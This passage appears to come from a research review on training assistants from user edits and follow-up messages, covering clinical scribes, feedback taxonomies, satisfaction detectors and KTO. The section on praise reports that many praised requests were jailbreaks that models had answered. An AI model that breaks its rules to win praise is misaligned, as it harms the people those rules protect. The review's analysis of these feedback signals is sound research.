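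GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The assistant recorded that "the user shortened the summary significantly" when people edited, but the note did not include any lengths, and later summaries did not get shorter.

The study was small, with 30 of 76 recruits remaining after the researchers excluded those who finished too fast or left the first summary unedited. Neither method it tested looked for similar past contexts as CIPHER does, so it does not show that CIPHER would fail with people, but the reductions of 31 and 73 per cent probably overstate how much editing CIPHER would save them.

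### Predicting the next request for a change

A model that can work out what users want should sometimes be able to predict what they will ask to change. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested this with EditRecBench, a benchmark built from WildChat-4.8M. Its "edit requests" are follow-up messages that ask the assistant to make a change, such as "remove comments". Given a conversation up to the assistant's latest piece of code, document or email, a model writes five guesses at the user's next request.

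Kikuta took one request from each of 12,298 users and tested the models on 1,136 requests from January to July 2025. Those months fall in the noisy period that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves out, but Kikuta removed users whose activity suggested automation. A language model split each real request into separate requirements, and a guess counted as correct only if it met all of them. The automated judging agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 cases. The main measure, pass@5, is the share of cases in which at least one of five guesses is correct.

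| Source of the guesses | pass@5, all requests | Requests with no new information | Requests with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five generic requests, such as "make it shorter" | 11% | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 13% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 32% | 7% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 47% | 57% | 18% |
| Any method tested | 61% | 70% | 30% |

The best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, was right with its first guess 28 per cent of the time. Every model did much worse when the request contained information that was not in the conversation. In one case, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user then asked it to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not been mentioned before. Requests with more requirements were also harder, and gpt-6.1-sol matched 66 per cent of those with one requirement but 13 per cent of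 those with three or more.

Wrong suggestions could annoy users, so Kikuta trained a second, smaller model to decide when to show the guesses. This gating model reads the conversation and the five guesses, and estimates the probability that one is right. The assistant shows the guesses only if the estimate passes a threshold. When the threshold was set to let through a fifth of the development cases, pass@5 among the suggestions shown rose by 12 to 25 points, depending on the model that made the guesses.

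For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of displayed lists that contained the right request rose from 47 to 62 per cent, but the gate hid 72 per cent of the lists. In 100 conversations, the user would see 28 lists, about 17 of which contained the right request, instead of 100 lists with 47 right. The gate therefore removes most of the wrong lists, but also nearly two-thirds of the useful ones. Kikuta did not test the gate on users, so it is unknown whether they would like it.

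The models in EditRecBench also had no record of the user's earlier conversations. A stored preference for brevity might help predict "make it shorter", but no description of the user's style would reveal the Monday meeting. A model asked to explain the request about the meeting as a preference would have to make one up.

### A preference the user can read

If an assistant writes down the preferences it infers, users can correct the ones it gets wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much such corrections help. About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between responses to moral dilemmas or between films. In two of the three conditions, participants saw three inferences about their preferences after each choice, such as that they loved emotional depth, and could either remove them or change their strength.

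Changing the strength made predictions of other choices 2.3 points more accurate for dilemmas and 2.6 points more accurate for films. Removing wrong inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no reliable effect for films. Yet people preferred the corrected profile in every case, even the one where it didn't reliably improve predictions. A user's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is also when a single edit has the most possible explanations.

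Users can correct only what they know about. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps written "memories" of its users, which draw on whole conversations and include facts as well as preferences. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 of them and found that only 4 per cent came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.6 per cent, among 7,051 memory updates. Users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained of inaccurate memories and asked to be able to view, edit and delete them.

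A wrong or overly broad description of a user's preference can do more damage than a wrong guess about one email, because the assistant applies it again and again. A user who once cut a chatty email may not want a short answer about a medicine. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured the effect of a stored preference for short answers. One such line cut Google Gemini's median answer from 482 words to 38. Across several models, answers written with a stored preference left out a critical item 14 points more often, mostly because they were shorter. When the researchers told models to say what they had left out, silent omissions fell to between 2 and 8 per cent.

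CIPHER's design could also make an error spread. Suppose it stores "formal in every email" after the user edits the email to Dr Lee, and then writes "Dear Sam" to a colleague. If the user finds this stiff but sends it anyway, CIPHER stores the same phrase again, now with the colleague's email as its context. After a few more such emails, the wrong phrase may outnumber any correct one among the five closest matches that CIPHER merges.

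*Remembered as Brief* recommends that systems show users their stored preferences and record where each one came from. A user who saw the entry "formal in every email, inferred from one edit to Dr Lee" could tell how little evidence there was and change "every email" to "emails to senior people".

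## When does an edit express something other than a preference?

Suppose the user who edited the email to Dr Lee also adds "As we agreed on the phone, I will send it by Friday". The user never mentioned a phone call in the request, so the assistant could not have written this sentence, however well it knew the user's preferences. This is an ungrounded edit, meaning it adds information the model didn't have. The request about the Monday meeting in EditRecBench had the same problem.

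Training on edits that add facts missing from the request can teach a model to make things up. If a user edits an email to mention a phone call and a deadline that weren't in the request, a model trained to imitate the edit can fit that example only by mentioning calls and deadlines more often, including in emails to people the user has never phoned. DPO has a similar weakness, because it trains the model to favor the email that mentions the call over the one that doesn't. In a medical record, the model could invent a test result.

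### What clinicians change

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 encounters from a scribe in everyday use across more than 50 specialties in the United States. It estimated that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

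That figure is rough. A language model flagged 57 per cent of the notes, and one of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters and judged 80 per cent of them to be true cases. Multiplying the two gives 45.6 per cent. Because the review covered only 20 encounters, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 52 per cent, and the calculation doesn't account for ungrounded edits that the model missed. The notes are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Most of the researchers also worked or interned at Abridge, which makes this kind of software, although the finding is unfavourable to the industry.

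One revised note can contain changes made for different reasons, so Jeong and colleagues divide it into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each come from a single intention. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives an example from Dutch-speaking clinics. The assistant's draft told a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician's reply began with sympathy, changed the wait to four weeks and offered further tests if the result was high. These changes include at least three atomic edits, and a developer who treated them as one edit would have to give them all the same explanation.

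Jeong and colleagues then classify each atomic edit in three ways:

| Question | Example of one answer | Example of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the medical content? | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: paragraphs become bullet points |
| If so, do the model's inputs support the change? | Grounded: the clinician adds a diagnosis that was in the earlier notes | Ungrounded: the clinician adds a lab result that the model never received |
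| Would most clinicians make it? | Global: the clinician corrects a wrong diagnosis | Personal: "year old" becomes "y.o." |

An ungrounded edit may be accurate. The label depends on what was in the model's inputs, so the same lab result would be grounded if the hospital had connected the assistant to its laboratory records. Jeong and colleagues also count clinical changes as ungrounded when they rest on a clinician's judgement or preference and nothing in the inputs explains them. Personal edits usually concern style, but some affect the medical content, for example when a cautious doctor changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia".

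Style seems to be a small part of what clinicians change in AI-drafted notes. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders read notes from 200 encounters and found that edits most often concerned orders such as lab tests (40.0 per cent), symptoms (30.3 per cent) and prescriptions (27.3 per cent), while 7.2 per cent concerned language style. Even an edit to the wording may have little to do with the clinician's taste, since a clinician may add a sentence to satisfy an insurer. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported more work correcting and rewriting drafts.

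Other edits reflect where the clinician works. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a model's draft. Much of their editing adapted a generic answer to local practice and their patients' expectations. These changes are neither fully global nor purely personal, since every doctor at one hospital might make them and no doctor at another would. A developer could use them to adapt the assistant to the first hospital, but they would be poor training data for a model that serves both.

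### Training with and without ungrounded edits

No public collection of clinicians' edits to AI drafts existed, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. It covers 5,821 admissions. Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, used patients' earlier notes to draft the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the main events, diagnoses and treatments.

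GPT-5.5 then simulated the clinician's edits by changing first the facts and then the style of each draft to match the summary that a real clinician had written for the same patient. The added facts therefore came from that clinician, who often knew things that the earlier notes did not contain. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable. They judged that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary and that the other four did not change the medical content.

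GPT-5.5 also sorted the edits into the categories in the table. Its labels for clinical and non-clinical edits matched the nurse practitioners' in 18 of 24 cases, and its labels for grounded and ungrounded edits matched earlier annotations by clinicians in 75 to 80 per cent of cases. Its labels for global and personal edits matched in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of those 25, so the distinction may be too vague for anyone to apply reliably.

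The researchers fine-tuned each model on three versions of the edited summaries. The first kept every edit. The second reversed the ungrounded edits, by deleting what the clinician had added or restoring what the clinician had removed. The third also reversed the personal edits. The table compares models fine-tuned on the first two versions with the model before fine-tuning. "Coverage" is the share of facts in the clinician's summary that the model's summary included, counting only facts supported by the earlier notes. "Support" is the share of the model's claims that those notes backed up.

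| Model | Training | Coverage | Support | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 17.3% | 86.4% | 2.3 |
| Gemma | All edits | 32.6% | 79.9% | 2.1 |
| Gemma | Ungrounded edits reversed | 30.3% | 87.6% | 3.2 |
| Qwen | None | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Qwen | Ungrounded edits reversed | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on every edit nearly doubled coverage but made the summaries less truthful. Llama's accuracy also fell, from 2.9 to 2.0. Reversing the ungrounded edits removed most or all of this damage but lowered coverage by 2.3 points for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. A developer who looked only at coverage would have chosen the unfiltered training and missed the invented content in the summaries.

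Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten admissions reached a similar conclusion. They judged the model trained on all edits less well grounded than the untrained model in eight cases. The model trained with ungrounded edits reversed was better than the untrained model in three cases, equal in six and worse in one.

Reversing the personal edits as well was harder to justify. Qwen and Llama then produced their best-supported summaries, but all three models' summaries overlapped less with the clinicians' wording. Some of that drop is expected after removing edits that copied a clinician's style. But Qwen and Llama also gained less in medical content, so some edits labelled "personal" had evidently contained useful facts. In the nurse practitioners' comparison, this version was better grounded than the untrained model in five cases and worse in four.

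A filter can be useful even if it misses some ungrounded edits. When the researchers reversed 0, 30, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the ungrounded edits in Qwen's data, accuracy was 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.3 respectively, and coverage hardly changed. The choice of filter still matters, because Qwen's accuracy reached only 2.9 when Claude Opus 4.8 sorted and reversed the edits. GPT-5.5 may have had an easier task because it was sorting its own edits.

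The damage in this experiment may be greater than real edits would cause. In Qwen's training data, the simulated clinician nearly tripled the length of the average draft, from 107 to 305 words, while the clinicians and scribes in an earlier dataset from Abridge changed about 6 per cent of the tokens. MIMIC-III also lacks some of the notes that clinicians had at the time, so some facts look ungrounded when they are not. But the underlying problem does not depend on the simulation. Jeong and colleagues also trained the models directly on summaries written from scratch by clinicians, who had known more than the models did, and the results were again less faithful to the notes on every measure.

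### When researchers take every edit as correct

The earlier dataset, from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), contains 215 AI-written notes from 10 physicians' consultations, along with the edited versions that doctors and scribes produced during their normal work. The paper's training method, SALT, compares each draft with its edited version word by word, then makes deleted words less likely and added or unchanged words more likely. If a doctor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", for instance, "daily" becomes less likely, while "doesn't", "patient" and "aspirin" become more likely.

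SALT uses the edit more precisely than methods that treat each text as a whole. On GPT-2, a small older model, SALT scored 0.394 for word overlap with the edited notes, compared with 0.381 for supervised training and 0.379 at best for DPO. Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker result to its penalty on the entire rejected summary, most of which the user had kept.

SALT does not distinguish between facts the model missed and facts that were never in the recording. In one example, the draft said "Fish oil" and the edited note said "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day". The doctor had stated the dose aloud, so the model could learn to include it. If the dose had come from an old prescription instead, SALT would have rewarded the same words, and the model would have learned to supply doses missing from the recording. The scores above would not reliably reveal this, because they compare the model's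 note with the edited note, not with the recording. For privacy reasons, nobody outside the clinics read the notes to check.

Yao and colleagues partly recognised this problem. They wrote that they could not tell whether a user had corrected an error or followed a personal preference. They advised developers to use corrections to improve the model for everyone and preferences to personalise it, but did not separate the two in their own training.

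### Errors that nobody edits

SALT also relies on the words that users leave alone, which Yao and colleagues call "human-verified information". But a user may leave a sentence alone even if it is wrong, because they didn't notice the error or because fixing it wasn't worth the trouble.

People catch most errors when they check carefully. *For the record*, a review of clinical dictation and scribe software, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But in one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The review adds that omissions are especially hard to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

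Checking is less complete in everyday use. Healthcare professionals surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70 per cent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors checked more. Some may have sensibly skimmed passages they knew to be reliable. The survey does not show that unchecked errors reached patients' records.

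Even experts can accept a suggestion that they would have rejected on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Relying too much on automated output in this way is called automation bias. Rating scans is a different task from editing drafts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. But Sharma and colleagues also saw it among their ophthalmologists, who were editing text.

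How much a developer can learn from an unedited draft depends on how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error, and clinicians find and correct 70 per cent of the errors but leave every sound draft alone. They edit 14 drafts, and 6 of the 86 unedited ones are still wrong, or 7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all drafts. But if the errors are omissions and clinicians find only 30 per cent of them, 14 of the 94 unedited drafts are wrong, or 15 per cent. The lack of an edit is then only weak evidence that a draft is complete.

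Some evidence suggests that omissions do slip through in this way. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated error detector on 1,570 draft replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded, so clinicians were fairly good at avoiding bad drafts. Yet a few subtle faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, for failing to refer the patient for more urgent care. The detector checked the drafts, not the messages finally sent, so clinicians may have fixed some of these faults.

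SALT reinforces an error that the user leaves in place, and the other ways of training on edits don't correct it. More data may not help either if real users keep missing the same kind of omission, because few of their edits will correct it. The simulated "weak" users in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by contrast, left faults at random, so they corrected each fault in some examples.

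Users who dislike a draft can also leave no edits because they write from scratch instead. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians began 42 per cent of their 919 replies from a blank page. Outside medicine, *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied people who edited AI drafts towards their own style. Those who cared most about originality were somewhat more likely to say that they would rather write alone next time. If they did, a developer who trained only on edits would get little more data from them. In the study of 1,570 drafts, that developer would learn from the 132 that clinicians used but miss the 1,438 that they discarded, which averaged about two and a half times as many errors.

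## What does the user's next message say about the previous answer?

Many users write back instead of editing or discarding a draft. Someone who dislikes the casual email to Dr Lee can type "more formal, please". But other replies just continue the task, so a developer has to work out in which messages the user is judging the previous answer.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts feedback in follow-up messages into one positive type and four negative ones, chosen to be recognisable from the words without much guessing about the user's state of mind. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how the user and the assistant come to understand each other, so its categories cover every turn by either side. The two classifications overlap roughly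 as follows.

| Type of feedback | A reply to the email draft | Nearest category in Shaikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thank you" | Acknowledgement |
| Rephrasing | "Write Dr Lee a formal email about the report" | Reformulation |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted a formal greeting" | Repair |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's not right" | Repair |
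| Asking for clarification | "Shouldn't it say when the report is due?" | Clarification |

The mildest negative follow-up is a request for something the answer should have included, which suggests that the rest was on the right track. Rephrasing is the hardest type to recognise from the message alone, because the user ignores the answer and asks again as if the conversation had just begun.

Some users ask again in a new conversation, which Shaikh and colleagues call a restart. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7 per cent of sessions began with the user repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. A developer who examines each conversation separately would miss these restarts.

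### Messages that are not feedback

Shaikh and colleagues also have categories for messages that continue the conversation. A "next turn" is the kind of message one would expect next, such as "Now write one to Dr Patel". A "follow-up", which is a narrower category than this report's "follow-up messages", builds on the answer. Their example is "Can you make it longer?", sent after the assistant has started a story. They take it as a sign that the user and the assistant understand each other.

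Liu and colleagues adopt the five types of feedback and agree that next turns and follow-ups are not among them. Yet one of their examples of implicit feedback is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which also builds on the answer. This seems to count as feedback because someone who asks for a plot could reasonably have expected labelled axes the first time. Someone who asks for a story may have had no length in mind until they read one, so a request to change its length would seem to be a follow-up.

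Researchers also find this distinction hard to make. When three members of Shaikh's team labelled 108 messages, much of their early disagreement was about clarifications and follow-ups. After they discussed the cases and labelled them again, their agreement reached 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other labelling schemes classify the user's next message differently, and they disagree about changes of topic. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) uses only two classes, a negative "refinement" and a positive "follow-up". *BoRP* (2026) rates users' acceptance from 1 to 5. Strong praise gets a 5, a question that builds on the answer gets a 4, and a random change of topic, such as dropping the email to Dr Lee and asking for a lasagne recipe,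 gets a neutral 3. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which labels developers' messages to a coding assistant, puts an unrelated question under "cannot judge", along with an error message pasted in without comment. *TRACE* (2026) lists an abrupt change of topic among its signs of dissatisfaction, because the user may have given up.

A request for a change can also mean that the user has changed their mind. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) studies messages that conflict with the user's own earlier requirements without acknowledging the conflict. Suppose a user asks for a one-line email, gets one, and then says "add two paragraphs on the background". The second message is poor evidence against the first draft, which was what the user had asked for. The language models in that study often misclassified such messages as normal dialogue.

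The same reaction may also mean different things from different people. For role-playing chatbots, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gives a language model 50 replies that one user has rated, along with that user's next reaction to each. The model then infers what reactions such as a correction or a change of direction mean from that user. The paper instructs the model to treat the reaction as evidence for interpreting the user's experience, not to use it in place of a rating. This approach is sensible, but it requires ratings that most users never give.

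### How common is feedback?

One of Don-Yehiya's team read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, and 77 of those (35 per cent) contained feedback. Those 77 conversations had 101 cases of feedback, made up of 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 errors pointed out with a correction, 13 errors pointed out without one, and 9 cases of praise. A second person labelled some of the same conversations, and the two agreed moderately well on what counted as feedback (a kappa of 0.65). Don-Yehiya and colleagues find it unsurprising that praise was rare, since users have less to gain from thanking the model than from correcting it, which may get them a better answer.

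They also compared these conversations with a sample of 100 from the 2019 chatbot that learned from its users' replies. That sample contained 48 errors by the bot but only 11 cases of feedback. They suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. But the older conversations were small talk by crowdworkers, who had little reason to insist on a correct answer.

Shaikh and colleagues found that repairs and reformulations together made up about 23 per cent of users' turns, averaged over WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. In a dataset where a person played the assistant, the figure was about 7 per cent, though the tasks differed. Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the probability that a turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12 per cent overall, but 30 per cent if the previous turn had also dealt with one.

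Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about 54 of these conversations separately to measure agreement:

| Labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Feedback or no feedback | 0.70 |
| Positive, negative or no feedback | 0.74 |
| Praise, the four negative types or no feedback | 0.60 |

People agree fairly well on whether a message is positive or negative, but less well on which kind of complaint it is. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The user's second message already contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations.

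These rates don't apply to chatbot users in general. The LMSYS conversations came from Don-Yehiya's set, which contains only conversations with feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample of only 34, all with a second user message, which most WildChat conversations lack. Don-Yehiya's 35 per cent is a better estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, though it also leaves out conversations with only one exchange.

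In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of users' experiences with assistants, 39.7 per cent of cases include an attempt by the user to recover from a bad answer, but only 11.5 per cent include an explicit complaint. A program that searched only for complaints would miss most of the recovery attempts.

### Can a model find the feedback?

Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they use language models to find the feedback. Two important measures of the models' performance are precision, the share of flagged messages that are feedback, and recall, the share of all feedback that the models flag.

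| Test | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, their own annotated conversations | Mixtral 8x7B | 43% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, every message labelled, Don-Yehiya's prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 27% |
| The same, with a new prompt that includes examples | GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 36% |

Mixtral flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and assigned 38 of those to the right type. It never confused praise with criticism. The prompt needed to describe the types. When the researchers asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. It often picked out the user's original request, which came before any answer. The model's confidence scores didn't help either, since it gave the top score of 5 to over 96 per cent of its findings.

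Some of Mixtral's mistakes are debatable. After a chatbot explained in general terms how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it a new question.

With Liu's new prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed almost two-thirds of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. The published scores imply that about 67 per cent of the messages in this test contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have done better, missing no feedback and flagging wrongly only about 33 per cent of the time.

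In a second test, the model also had to separate positive from negative feedback. Only 30 per cent of its negative labels and 26 per cent of its positive labels were correct. But the averages reported for this test imply that only about a quarter of the messages contained feedback, which means the two tests can't have covered the same mix of messages. So the model's true accuracy is uncertain, though it did not do well on either test.

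Other studies report better results on somewhat different tasks. GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 score of 0.75 when it sorted messages into Shaikh's categories, but the test covered only the 108 messages the researchers had labelled, including assistant turns. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 detected satisfaction with 91.7 per cent accuracy, and with precision and recall of about 73 per cent. This implies that only about 15 per cent of the cases showed satisfaction, so a detector that never found any would have been about 85 per cent accurate. Precision and recall are therefore more informative here than accuracy.

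Newer systems also use evidence other than the message itself. TRACE combines what the user writes with thumbs-down ratings, failed database queries and abandoned sessions. It gives each sign a weight of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5, multiplies this by the detector's confidence and keeps the highest result. A session goes on to further analysis if that result is at least 0.7. A rephrasing with a weight of 0.8 would pass at 90 per cent confidence (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). A sign with a weight of 0.5 could never pass by itself, even at full confidence. This reduces false alarms but ignores milder dissatisfaction.

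All these tests also depend on what annotators believe the user meant. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses the user's own judgement instead. In its 107 ChatGPT conversations, users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and the researchers labelled the next user message as dissatisfied. About 18 per cent of the 824 user messages received this label. Some of these messages may not express any displeasure, which makes dissatisfaction harder to detect, but this task is closer to what a developer wants to know.

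### What praise rewards

People and models can both recognise praise such as "thank you", but users don't always praise answers that a developer would want more of. From each of the two collections, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn criticism and 1,000 at random. They scored the requests for toxicity with an automated tool, the Perspective API. In both collections, the requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests that it could have refused.

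They also scored the requests on seven aspects of quality, such as how specific they were. The averages differed between the collections:

| Requests | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Answer drew criticism | 0.231 | 0.317 |
| Answer drew praise | 0.181 | 0.331 |

Many of the praised LMSYS requests were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Some of these users praised the model partly to get it to continue with a harmful task. WildChat's praised requests were the best of its three groups on average, largely because they scored much higher for creativity (0.546, compared with 0.236 for random requests). Liu and colleagues suggest that these users may have been praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests.

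Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before criticism, so there is little reason to think that most criticism comes from people whose harmful requests the model has refused.

The differences in toxicity are small, and they rest on automatic labels that may often be wrong. In the second test above, only about a quarter of the messages that GPT-4o-mini labeled as praise really were praise. Random errors would usually hide a difference in toxicity, but systematic ones could create one. The jailbreaks that the researchers read themselves are stronger evidence. They show that a developer who trained a model to repeat every praised answer would sometimes reward it for breaking its rules.

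### Measuring satisfaction

Companies also use follow-up messages to measure user satisfaction. A detector used for this can misjudge some messages, as long as its mistakes don't distort comparisons between groups or over time.

Microsoft researchers describe one such method, SPUR. As Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, explain, it has three steps:

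1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It goes through these lists in batches and condenses them into two short checklists, one of satisfied behaviour and one of dissatisfied behaviour.
3. It scores unrated conversations against the checklists.

A satisfied user might ask a further question out of curiosity, while a dissatisfied one might keep rewording the same question. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses a final score from −100 to 100, calculated by subtracting the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score. Developers can see which checklist items produced this score, which they couldn't do with a single number from a reward model.

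Lin and colleagues report that SPUR predicted users' ratings better than existing methods when there were few rated conversations to learn from. But SPUR learns the signs of satisfaction from the small minority of users who give ratings, and people who never rate may show satisfaction differently. SPUR is also designed to score whole conversations, and it did poorly when *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on single messages. A good score for a conversation should therefore not be read as approval of each answer in it.

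*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study to use next messages as evidence. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They had a language model label interactions as good, bad or unknown, according to whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025.

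In the first of two checks on these labels, three people labelled 149 WildChat messages. Their average agreement was only 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, and the model's agreement with the majority was 0.14. The annotators saw the user's messages but not the assistant's answer, which probably made the labelling harder. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier, arguing that satisfaction is inherently hard to infer from text.

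The second check used about 60,000 answers that users had rated and then followed with another message. Of these ratings, 86 per cent were thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labelled good as bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely. Leaving aside the unknowns, 100 rated answers would therefore work out roughly like this:

| User's rating | Next message labelled good | Next message labelled bad |
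|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 78 | 8 |
| Thumbs-down | 7 | 7 |

The chance of a thumbs-up is 86 per cent overall, about 92 per cent when the user's next message is labelled "good", and just over half when it is labelled "bad". The labels therefore carry information, but the classifier is unreliable for judging single answers, since users had approved of about half the answers followed by a "bad" message. People who rate an answer and then keep chatting may also differ from other users.

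The rise from three to more than four good interactions per bad one may reflect better answers, but some of it could have come from people using ChatGPT differently. Questions drew better reactions than requests to produce something, and their share of messages grew from about 46 to 52 per cent between July 2024 and June 2025. The ratio also varied by topic, from 1.7 for images and other media to more than 7 for self-expression, which includes chatting and talking about personal matters.

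The ChatGPT results contrast with those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues found ten times as much criticism as praise. ChatGPT in 2025 was a better assistant than most of the 2023 models in that collection, and its users were not there to test it. The definitions probably matter too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count only praise that the user puts into words, whereas several later schemes count continuing without complaint as approval. Chatterji and colleagues did not publish their classifier's prompt, so outsiders can't tell how it would label a message like "Now write one to Dr Patel".

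## Can follow-up messages be reduced to labels for training?

Developers who train on follow-up messages usually turn each one into a label. A detector finds the messages that contain feedback, and the system marks the answer before each one as good or bad. Training then makes the good answers more likely, the bad ones less likely, or both. If a user replies "too casual" to the email to Dr Lee, the system marks the draft as bad, and in the simplest version it doesn't use the words "too casual" again.

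Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with LMSYS-Chat-1M. About a third of its conversations, 334,319, went beyond one exchange. Mixtral labeled 173,859 cases of feedback in them, with about 15 times as much criticism as praise. Many of these labels must be wrong, because Mixtral's precision was low.

For their main experiment, they kept only the 8,448 praised answers and used them to fine-tune Mistral 7B and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. One annotator compared 100 answers from each fine-tuned model with those of the same model before fine-tuning, without knowing which was which. The annotator preferred the fine-tuned answers 69 per cent of the time for the smaller Pythia model, 81.5 per cent for the larger one and 77 per cent for Mistral. But the models had only been pretrained and had not yet learned to answer requests, so almost any chat data would have helped them.

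### KTO: learning from single answers

The criticism was harder to use because DPO needs two answers to the same request, and a chat log normally contains one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

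As in DPO, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. For each answer, KTO calculates

r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

and compares it with a reference point z, which estimates how far the model has moved from π₀ in general. The loss for one answer is

good answer: λ₊ (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad answer: λ₋ (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

where λ₊ and λ₋ set how much good and bad answers count. To estimate z cheaply, KTO matches each request in a batch with the answer to a different request, averages the same log ratio over these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative.

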